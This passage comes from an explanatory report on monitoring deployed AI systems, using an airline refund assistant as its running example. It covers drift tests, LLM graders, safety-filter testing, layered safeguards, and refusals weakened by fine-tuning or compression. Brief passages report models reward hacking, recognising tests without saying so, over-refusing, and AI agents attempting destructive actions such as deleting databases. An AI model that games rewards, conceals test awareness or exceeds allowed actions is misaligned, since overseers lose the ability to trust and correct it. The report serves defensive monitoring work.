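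The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the whole shape of two distributions, did better in Singh's simulation. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size and detected up to 90% of the days with a large real change. Singh also recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. The correction makes sense in theory, but the full results show the same number of false alarms with and without it, so this experiment does not demonstrate its benefit.

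A *sequential test* treats the days as one continuous record instead of judging each day afresh. A long-established example from factory quality control is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)*

Here *xₜ* is the number of wrong answers found on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose staff check 100 refund answers a day and expect two to be wrong when the assistant just meets its standard. They set *k* at 3 and investigate when the running total *S* exceeds 5. If they find 4, 5, 3 and 6 wrong answers on four successive days, *S* is 1, 3, 3 and then 6, so they investigate on the fourth day. CUSUM detects this decline because it adds up small daily excesses. A rule that looked at each day separately and required seven wrong answers would have missed it. At two wrong answers a day, either rule would give a false alarm less than once in six months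 on average.

Tuning such a test is difficult. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust several detectors to give no false alarms on unchanging data. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, then missed every real change in one standard benchmark, and two other detectors gave false alarms at every setting. Because the paper promotes its own detector, which made no mistakes in the same comparison, its ranking needs independent confirmation.

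Some newer sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. They work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with one euro and stakes part of the money each day. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%, so an operator can limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% by raising the alarm only at 20 euros.

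*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this approach to calibration. According to the paper, the test may catch brief changes late or miss them, and it is insensitive at the start, before evidence has accumulated. That early insensitivity is a drawback for AI systems, because a new release is a likely time for something to go wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its normal level, so a harmless change in the inputs should not set off an alarm.

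### Do drift alarms coincide with lost accuracy?

Shifts in the data often do not show whether a model is getting worse. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate while their data drifted. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that takes account of the system around the model, and reports from practitioners' accounts that some shifts do no harm and some failures cause no detectable shift.

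In one of their examples, a shopping site's records suddenly show fewer page visits by younger users. An advertising campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, in which case engineers don't need to do anything. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, and retraining on them would make the model worse. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, so engineers need other information, such as the marketing calendar and the error logs, to tell them apart.

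In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) compared alarms directly with errors. They trained random forests to predict failures in two public datasets, one on hard disks from 2015 and one on computing jobs in a Google cluster from 2011. For each period, they tested whether the model's error rate had changed since training, then checked whether a KS test on the input data, which did not use the true outcomes, had raised an alarm. Their method, McUDI, applies the KS test only to the inputs the model relies on most.

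| | Disks: KS | Disks: McUDI | Jobs: KS | Jobs: McUDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a real change in error that set off an alarm | 72% | 69% | 90% | 82% |
| Periods without one that stayed quiet | 9% | 44% | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 41% | 57% | 45% | 42% |

Tossing a coin would average 50%. The KS test caught most of the real changes only because it raised an alarm nearly all the time. McUDI was somewhat better on disks and no better on jobs. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues emphasise that McUDI reduced the disk records that experts had to label for retraining by 260,000, but that is only 6.5% of four million. McUDI called for retraining in about 23 of 25 periods. The alarms were mostly detecting changes too small to matter, since a disk model that was never retrained scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.91 with constant retraining.

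These data are old and the models are simple. More recently, Leest and colleagues wrote that drift measures correlate weakly with real loss of performance, but they cite studies of practitioners, not new measurements. One of those studies, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), used focus groups and did not check the engineers' accounts against their dashboards or incident records.

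An experiment in Leest and colleagues' 2026 paper helps explain the weak link. A music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. If people are listening less, more of them will leave. If the software has instead failed to match some listeners with their activity and recorded zeros, those listeners are no more likely to leave than before, but the model will predict that they are. The researchers simulated both cases and tested two established ways to estimate the model's performance without knowing who left. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on a performance score from 0 to 1.

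| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Assume people changed | Assume records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, an engineer would have done better to assume that the model was as good as before. The airline should therefore check its data connections before it interprets a drift alarm. Looking for empty ticket-type fields takes minutes and could rule out a class of explanations.

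Another approach is to watch for disagreement between models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. The method records how much these versions disagree with the main prediction on familiar cases, then raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. The researchers tested it on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and lost little accuracy on later patients, so the method correctly raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults up to 52 and tested it on older people, accuracy fell and the method raised alarms.

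This is better evidence than most drift detectors have, because the alarms tracked the loss of accuracy in both directions. But the method was unreliable with few cases. On a heart-disease dataset, it detected the decline in 38% of trials with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment. The method also depends on the versions disagreeing when they are wrong. If the airline changes its cancellation rule and nobody updates the documents, every version may give the same outdated answer.

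### How many answers does someone have to check?

Comparing answers with the policy avoids this guesswork, but detecting a small decline takes a lot of comparisons. Suppose an AI agent completes 80% of its tasks and a new version completes 77%. To compare them, an engineer accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

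*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two chances. With *p₁* = 0.80 and *p₂* = 0.77, *n* is about 2,900. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. To detect the assistant's fall from 98.55% to 98%, the airline would have to check about 8,800 answers from each period, which is every refund answer for more than four days.

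Its current monthly check of 50 answers is nearly useless for this. If accuracy fell to 95%, a sample of 50 would still contain at most one wrong answer 28% of the time. A sample this small can reveal a serious fault, and staff may learn from reading the answers, but it cannot show that the assistant meets its standard.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only those with different results affect the comparison. If 5% of tasks changed from success to failure and 2% changed the other way, about 600 tasks would be enough to detect the three-point fall. This is the main statistical advantage of fixed test prompts, which an operator can run every night and after each change. Because the prompts stay the same, a lower score cannot come from a change in what customers ask.

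Fixed prompts can't reveal that customers have started asking about something new. They also go out of date when the airline's policy changes, and they may be too easy. Anthropic's tests missed serving faults in 2025 partly because Claude recovered from isolated mistakes and still answered correctly. The airline could add a few real questions each week, especially ones the assistant got wrong, while keeping an unchanged core for comparison.

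### When another model does the grading

Few companies can pay people to check thousands of answers, so many now use a second language model as a grader, or judge. The airline could give the grader a customer's question, the assistant's answer and the current policy, and ask whether the answer fits both the question and the policy. The airline could then check all 2,000 refund answers a day instead of 50 a month.

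A grader makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones. When the assistant is 98% accurate, the grader flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.8% of answers. If accuracy falls to 95%, it flags 6.4%. But if accuracy stays at 98% and the grader becomes stricter, wrongly flagging 5% of right answers, it flags 6.7%. Someone who saw only the flag rate would probably conclude that the assistant had got worse.

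This can happen when an operator replaces the grader with a newer version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined a system that scored proposals, in which version 3.2 of the open model Mistral-Small replaced version 3.1. The instructions and the pass mark stayed the same. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new grader gave 93% of all proposals the same score. The system still produced scores, but they no longer distinguished good proposals from bad ones. This result comes from one replacement in one system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

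*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a safeguard called an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items people have already graded. The airline could keep 300 old answers, each with the policy that applied at the time and a refund specialist's verdict, and have the grader score them again every week. If its scores for these old answers change, the grader has changed. If only the scores for new answers fall, the cause is something other than the grader.

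A grader can also become unreliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) defines *judge drift* as a loss of agreement between a fixed grader and human judgment as the cases change. A grader that handled ordinary refunds well might misapply the rules on strikes. The anchor set would not reveal this because its old answers include few strike cases, so people also have to grade some new answers.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how one team checks the automated grader that decides which explanations of recommended items customers see. Language models write the explanations, and each week people review about 300 of them, including some that the grader rejected, with extra weight on newer items. The team compares the grader's agreement with the reviewers to the reviewers' agreement with one another, since it is unreasonable to expect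 a machine to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. The reviewers also find problems that the agreement statistics miss, such as cases that the grading rules do not cover.

Having the model assess its own work adds even less computing, because the server has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic prompts Claude to write a short safety assessment after each reply. With Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, while flagging 1% of the rest. These figures do not account for harmful conversations that both the assessments and the classifier missed.

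These results concern people who misuse a model and may not hold for declining quality. A model that misreads a refund rule when it answers may well misread it again when it grades the answer. The airline would do better to grade with a different model and give that model the policy directly, instead of relying on the same document search.

### Measuring inside the model

All these signals come from outside the model. Developers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. One technique is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to get a better score. Goodfire sells tools of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

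*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another technique, which translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

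Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more work into such tools. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's words may miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

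Like a vibration sensor, internal monitors might detect a problem before it affects the output. But nobody has measured a P-F interval for them, and most research on them focuses on cheating or concealment, which are not the airline's usual problems. An assistant that was given last year's policy and faithfully follows it may show nothing unusual inside. The airline also rents its model through a connection that carries only text, so it would have to rely on the developer to run these monitors and report the results.

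## How can an operator tell that a safeguard has stopped working?

Like a smoke alarm when there is no fire, the airline's harm filter is usually quiet whether or not it works, because the model rarely writes anything that needs blocking.

*Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (Efficient Plant, 2003), by the manager of the reliability-centred maintenance (RCM) programme at a Californian nuclear plant, explains why engineers overlook hidden failures. A broken backup pump seems harmless if they consider one failure at a time, so they have to ask what would happen if a second part failed.

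### How often to test

The US Navy's *RCM Handbook* recommends failure-finding tests for protective devices. Engineers can test the filter this way by sending it a text that it should block. The model would normally refuse to write such a text, so they have to insert it at the point where the model's replies reach the filter. They also have to test the live filter, because a copy would pass the test even if an update had disconnected the live one.

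If a failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, it lasts half the interval on average before a test finds it. With tests *τ* days apart and an average of *M* days between failures, the share of time that the filter is down, its *average unavailability*, is approximately

*U ≈ τ / (2M)*

The approximation assumes that *τ* is much shorter than *M* and that repairs are quick. If the airline's filter fails on average once every 400 days and staff test it every week, *U* is 7 / 800, or 0.875%, about three days a year. RCM Handbook's web page *Failure Finding Intervals* rearranges the formula to give the test interval, *τ = 2 × U × M*. To reduce unavailability to 0.25%, the airline would have to test every two days.

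How much downtime is acceptable depends on how often the filter is needed. Suppose the airline's model writes a harmful reply once every ten days. If the filter is down 0.25% of the time, one of these replies will get through about every 4,000 days, or 11 years. A public chatbot with the same filter might receive 2,000 harmful requests a day. With weekly tests, an average of 17.5 of them a day would arrive while the filter was down, when only the model's own refusals could stop them. With tests every two days, the average would be five. These requests would all arrive during outages, which come after about 400 days of normal operation. With weekly tests, each outage would leave an average of about 7,000 harmful requests unfiltered.

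*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts this formula to devices needed at most about once a year. Tests are meant to find a fault before the device is next needed, which is impossible for a filter that receives 2,000 harmful requests a day. The formula still gives the share of time that the filter is down if nobody notices the harmful replies that get through. Outages will be shorter if users report those replies quickly.

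The figure of 400 days is the weakest part of the calculation. Even if it is right, the airline should expect the filter to pass about 57 weekly tests before one finds a fault. A first year without a failure would prove little, because a filter that failed every 122 days on average would still have a 5% chance of achieving it, and that filter would be down 2.9% of the time. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety systems by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a component that would pass 56 yearly tests before its first failure. A plant with 25 of them would see a failure about every second year. A developer that runs the same filter for many customers could pool their test results in the same way.

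Testing a filter costs almost nothing, whereas testing a valve may require stopping a factory. Hourly tests would reduce the airline's 0.875% to about 0.005%. The airline could also make a failure obvious by sending only replies that the filter has approved. If the filter were disconnected, the assistant would stop replying and customers would complain within minutes. If a test finds the filter down, staff can run every reply sent since the last successful test through the repaired filter to see which ones it would have blocked.

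### A filter that fails on some requests

These calculations treat the filter as either working or broken. AI safeguards more often fail on some inputs while still working on others. A filter might block threats in English but miss them in Polish, and an hourly test with one English threat would never reveal this.

HSE illustrates the problem using a shutdown valve with an invented failure rate of 0.016 a year. The plant can test the valve fully only every four years, so its average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2%. A partial test every three months can detect some of the faults, which reduces average unavailability to 1.5%. Even if engineers ran the partial test every hour, it would fall only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults would still go undetected until the full test.

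The airline therefore needs to send the filter one obviously harmful text every hour to check that it is connected. It also needs to run a larger, more varied set of texts, less often and after every change, to check what the filter catches. The airline's standard is to block at least 99 in 100 harmful replies. A filter that missed 1% would block all 300 texts in a test only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 is reasonable evidence that the filter meets the standard. This evidence covers only the kinds of text in the set, so the airline should draw the texts from what its customers send, in all their languages, and make them look like ordinary traffic, partly because some models can recognise a test.

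### Missed harms and false blocks

A filter can mistakenly let a harmful reply through (a missed harm) or block a harmless one (a false block). Most filters score each reply, for example from 0 to 1, and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false blocks.

Here is what three settings might mean for the airline over ten years, if its model writes 10,000 harmless replies a day and one harmful reply every ten days:

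| Threshold | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Missed in ten years | Blocked wrongly in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.02% | 18 | 7,300 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 4 | 36,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 1% | 2 | 365,000 |

Over a decade, moving from 0.5 to 0.3 would stop about two more harmful replies and block about 330,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the harmful replies could lead to someone's death, but not if they were only rude.

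Measuring both missed harms and false blocks also helps to explain why a filter is performing worse. If missed harms rise and false blocks fall, someone has probably raised the threshold for blocking. If missed harms rise and false blocks stay the same, the filter has become worse at telling harmful content from harmless content, and moving the threshold will only reduce one mistake by increasing the other. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds, but did not say how many more false blocks it expected.

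### Long conversations

In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

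In May 2026 it announced changes in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had retrained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. A separate model now also writes short notes about serious risks, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved as follows:

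| Kind of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also checked for the opposite mistake and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

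Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, separated the effect of gradual disclosure from the effect of conversation length. They worked with three mental health support workers to write 21-message conversations in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly or avoiding friends. One version has all five signs in the last message, and the other has one in every fifth message. The support workers decided how strongly a good reply should respond, and an AI grader compared each model's last reply with that standard.

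| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The conversations were equally long in both versions, so length alone cannot explain the difference. The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out, but their standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but usually less firmly than they wanted. The grader was a Claude model and might have graded other Claude models too generously, though its grades closely matched a human's on a sample of 80 replies.

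These results are compatible with OpenAI's reported gains. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra safeguards of a finished product, and their users were troubled but not in immediate danger, whereas OpenAI had worked on acute cases. But a test set of single, explicit messages would have greatly overstated how well GPT-5.5 responds to users who reveal their troubles gradually. The airline's filter has a similar gap. It checks one reply at a time, so it can't detect harm that is apparent only from the whole conversation.

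### After fine-tuning

Companies often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on their own examples. This can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with harmful requests before and after ordinary fine-tuning. It compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with a lighter method called LoRA, which limits how much the weights can change.

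| Fine-tuning | Complied with harmful requests | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is more worrying for an operator than the second, although the second has the most dramatic figure. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 14 points, so an ordinary quality test would probably have stopped its release. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the model lost only about three points but complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

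A little further training repaired the damage. Ten examples of proper refusals were enough to reduce harmful compliance to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough in one fine-tuned on 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can still detect harmful requests, but that detection no longer triggers a refusal. A model that refused everything would also score zero, so anyone who uses this remedy should also check whether the model refuses harmless requests.

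In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present a software library that scores false refusals separately and includes four kinds of remedy: protecting refusals during fine-tuning, adjusting the weights afterwards, training the model to forget harmful material, and correcting its internal activity as it replies. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the loss of safeguards, because it exists only in the fine-tuned version, not in the model the original developer tested.

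Fine-tuning weakens refusals in some models but not in others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found that medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the model it came from, but three others were less safe. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model trained on medicine is safer for patients.

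### After compression

Operators also compress models to save memory and money, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits (*quantization*). They then tend to check only whether the smaller copy still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this check on 51 combinations of small models and storage formats. In nine, writing quality improved or fell by no more than two percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

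Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller and less consistent effects in three small models. In one test, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24% of cases, against 18% for the original. In the other test, the compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer prompts written to get around its safeguards (35%, against 45% for the original), but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled them. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test. A different format with a similar number of bits affected neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B, so the amount of compression does not predict the result.

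Both papers recommend testing the safety of each compressed copy directly. Kaya adds a precaution, because even very mild compression, which left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same, changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of individual prompts. An engineer therefore learns little from finding one request that the original refused and the copy answered. The original and the copy have to answer the same large set of requests, and a mildly compressed copy should answer it too, to show how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

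Server settings can have the same effect without any new copy of the model. A model keeps a working memory of the conversation as it writes, and operators can compress that too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 11 models and found that refusals could collapse suddenly without any sign of it in a standard measure of text quality. Some models lost their refusals at 6 bits and others only at 2, so no single setting suited them all. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that refusals also fell when a program condensed the text before the model read it, and restored them by adding a corrective signal to the condensed version. The airline rents its model and might never learn of such a change, so it has good reason to run its safety tests on a schedule as well as after its own updates.

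### After a version change

A new version of a model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about biological research. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and was no better at catching harmful ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models that handle images as well as text, and found that newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less than older ones.

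Other changes are small. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that false refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on one set of prompts, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Successive versions from one developer resembled each other more than they resembled other developers' models. The airline could therefore use its old results as a starting point, but it would have to test the new version to learn which way its behavior had changed.

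An operator also has to know which version of a model it is testing. During data collection for *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), the older Opus 4.8 processed 50 of the 112 batches of work requested from Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in each response that named the model. An operator that does not record this field could attribute one model's results to another.

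### When do several safeguards multiply?

Because every safeguard misses something, operators combine them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers, lists of forbidden content and human reviewers. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent.

That is correct only if the second layer does as well on the requests that the first one missed as it does on the rest. The general rule is

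*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

Yang tested this on 560 actions that an AI agent should not take, such as deleting a company's database. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each layer alone misses | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
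| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The AI judge did about as well on the actions that the rules had missed as on the others, so an operator could multiply the miss rates of the rules and the judge to estimate how many dangerous actions would get past both. But when one of two AI judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. An operator that multiplied the two judges' miss rates would have expected about six dangerous actions to get past both, but 29 did.

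Two layers can fail together even if different people build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a newer study of programs written by AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

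Two filters can tend to miss the same requests because those requests are hard, even if the filters share no training. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses half. Each filter then misses 5.9% overall. If their misses were independent across all requests, both would miss the same request 0.35% of the time. But if their misses are independent only among requests of equal difficulty, both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which brings the overall rate to about 2.5%, seven times as high. In Yang's data, shared difficulty could account for 32% to 62% of the link between the judges, depending on how one measured it.

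A single event can also disable several layers at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If the airline had two filters, each down 0.875% of the time, both would be down about 0.01% of the time if they failed independently. If one failure in ten disabled both, for instance because an update broke their shared connection, the formulas in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides give a figure near 0.1%, and adding a third filter on the same connection would barely lower it.

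A layer's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to its value. Yang expanded the rule layer and reduced its miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had let through. The airline should still test each layer separately, because otherwise the model's refusals could hide a filter that has stopped working. It should then run the same requests through all the layers and count how many get past all of them.

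Even a good result from such a test can become invalid. Yang's test actions were not designed to get past these particular layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write a request that avoided them. The rule layer also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from fields the rules did not cover.

Human reviewers at OpenAI see only conversations that the automated systems have flagged. They can correct false alarms but can't catch what those systems missed, so multiplying their error rate into the total would be wrong. To find missed conversations, the airline would also have to give staff a random sample of unflagged ones. In Yang's study, some judges referred doubtful actions to a person, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. When no one is on duty overnight, a referral protects the airline's customer only if the software holds the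 reply until someone has read it.

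## When should a model be retrained, rolled back or withdrawn?

An RCM team decides how to deal with each failure mode before it happens. The decision tree in WBDG has four outcomes. Engineers can act on condition, when a measurement shows that a failure is developing. They can act at fixed intervals, whatever the measurements show. They can redesign the system, add a backup or accept the risk. Or they can let the item run to failure and then repair it.

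Any maintenance task must address the failure mode in question, reduce the probability of failure and be worth its cost. WBDG puts safety and security ahead of cost, so cost should be used to choose between tasks only once the system is safe.

Four of the airline assistant's failure modes lead to four different outcomes:

- **A surge of strike questions: act on condition.** The assistant gets 99% of ordinary refund questions right and 90% of those about strikes, so its accuracy is 0.99 − 0.09*s*, where *s* is the share about strikes. It falls below the standard of 98% when *s* passes 11%. If the share reaches 8%, a refund specialist can write out the strike rules with worked examples and add them to the document collection.
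- **The expiring password: act at intervals.** Its age limit is known, so staff replace it every eleven months.
- **Wrong refunds on tickets with several flights: redesign.** Maintenance cannot cure a mistake that the model has always made, but ordinary software can calculate the amount and leave the model to explain it.
- **An outdated name for an airport lounge: run to failure.** Customers will still find the lounge, and somebody can correct the name when one of them mentions it.

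The last of these is still a decision, because the airline has judged that the occasional confusion doesn't justify the effort of looking for old lounge names. It also needs someone to receive the complaint.

### Seven repairs

When something does go wrong, the airline has several possible repairs. The times below are rough estimates for a company of its kind.

| Repair | Time needed | Can the airline undo it? | What to retest |
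|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | Minutes to hours | Yes | Questions that the document answers |
| Change the prompt | Minutes to hours | Yes | A broad sample of replies |
| Adjust the filter threshold | Minutes | Yes | Missed harms and false blocks |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Yes, while both versions exist | Whether the old version works with today's documents and software |
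| Retrain the model | Days to weeks | Yes, if someone kept the old weights | Everything, including refusals |
| Replace the model | Weeks to months | Only until the developer shuts the old one down | Everything, including the prompt and the format of replies |
| Withdraw the assistant | Minutes | Yes | Whether staff can cope; the whole system before it returns |

The quickest repair is not always the right one. If the search returns last year's policy, removing the old document fixes the fault, while telling the model in the prompt to prefer recent rules may only hide it.

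Some repairs change how the system uses the model's output. *Recalibration*, which *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts with retraining, corrects the probabilities that a model reports without changing the model itself. Suppose the assistant passes a question to staff whenever its confidence is below 85%, but it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Recalibration lowers that 90% to 80%, which sends those questions to staff but doesn't make the model's own answers about refunds more accurate.

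Rollback works best soon after a change, when the old version is recent and has a record in service. The airline does not need to prove that the change caused the trouble before rolling back. If a rollback costs $500 in staff time and lost improvements, a faulty update does $5,000 of damage a day, and an investigation takes a day, rolling back first is cheaper whenever the chance that the update caused the trouble exceeds 10%. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, so a large service may have to allow for further damage during the rollback.

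Rollback doesn't fix a problem caused by a change in the world. If the airline has extended free cancellation to 48 hours, restoring last month's version of the assistant and its documents will bring back the 24-hour rule. Rollback can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed.

A company that rents its model may be unable to retrain it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running only until OpenAI shuts down the base models.

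### How often to retrain

As with the airport's pumps, scheduled replacement does nothing for a failure whose rate is constant. If *λ* is the average number of failures a day, the probability that a working system of any age fails within the next *Δ* days is

*1 − e^(−λΔ)*

An update to the booking software might rename a field the assistant needs. If this happens once every 400 days on average, the chance of it happening in the next 30 days is about 7%, whether the model is a week old or two years old.

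The costs lead to the same conclusion. If the airline replaces the model every *T* days at a cost of *K*, and failures occur at an average rate of *λ* per day and cost *C* each, the average daily cost is *K/T + λC*. Only the first term depends on *T*, and it shrinks as *T* grows, so the cheapest schedule is never to replace the model. Replacing it every 30 days at $20,000 each time would cost about $667 a day and would not stop fields from being renamed.

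A steady decline is different. Suppose an online shop uses a model to forecast demand, and the forecasts cost it nothing extra on the day of retraining, $100 on the next day, $200 on the day after and so on. If losses grow by *a* a day, they average *aT/2* over an interval of *T* days. The average daily cost is

*K/T + aT/2*

Setting the derivative, *−K/T² + a/2*, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

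*T = √(2K/a)*

With *K* = $20,000 and *a* = $100, this is √400, or 20 days. The shop then pays $1,000 a day for retraining and loses $1,000 a day to stale forecasts. Retraining every 10 or every 40 days would bring the total to $2,500 a day instead of $2,000, so an interval that is wrong by a factor of two costs only a quarter more. This tolerance is reassuring because few companies know *a* precisely.

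The formula assumes that losses rise in a straight line, that retraining removes them completely and at once, and that both costs stay the same. These assumptions matter to different degrees:

- **Delay.** If it takes five days to train, test and release a model, each one is already five days out of date when it enters service. This adds $500 a day but leaves the best interval at 20 days.
- **Levelling off.** If losses stop growing at $1,500 a day, never retraining costs $1,500 a day in the long run, which is less than any schedule.
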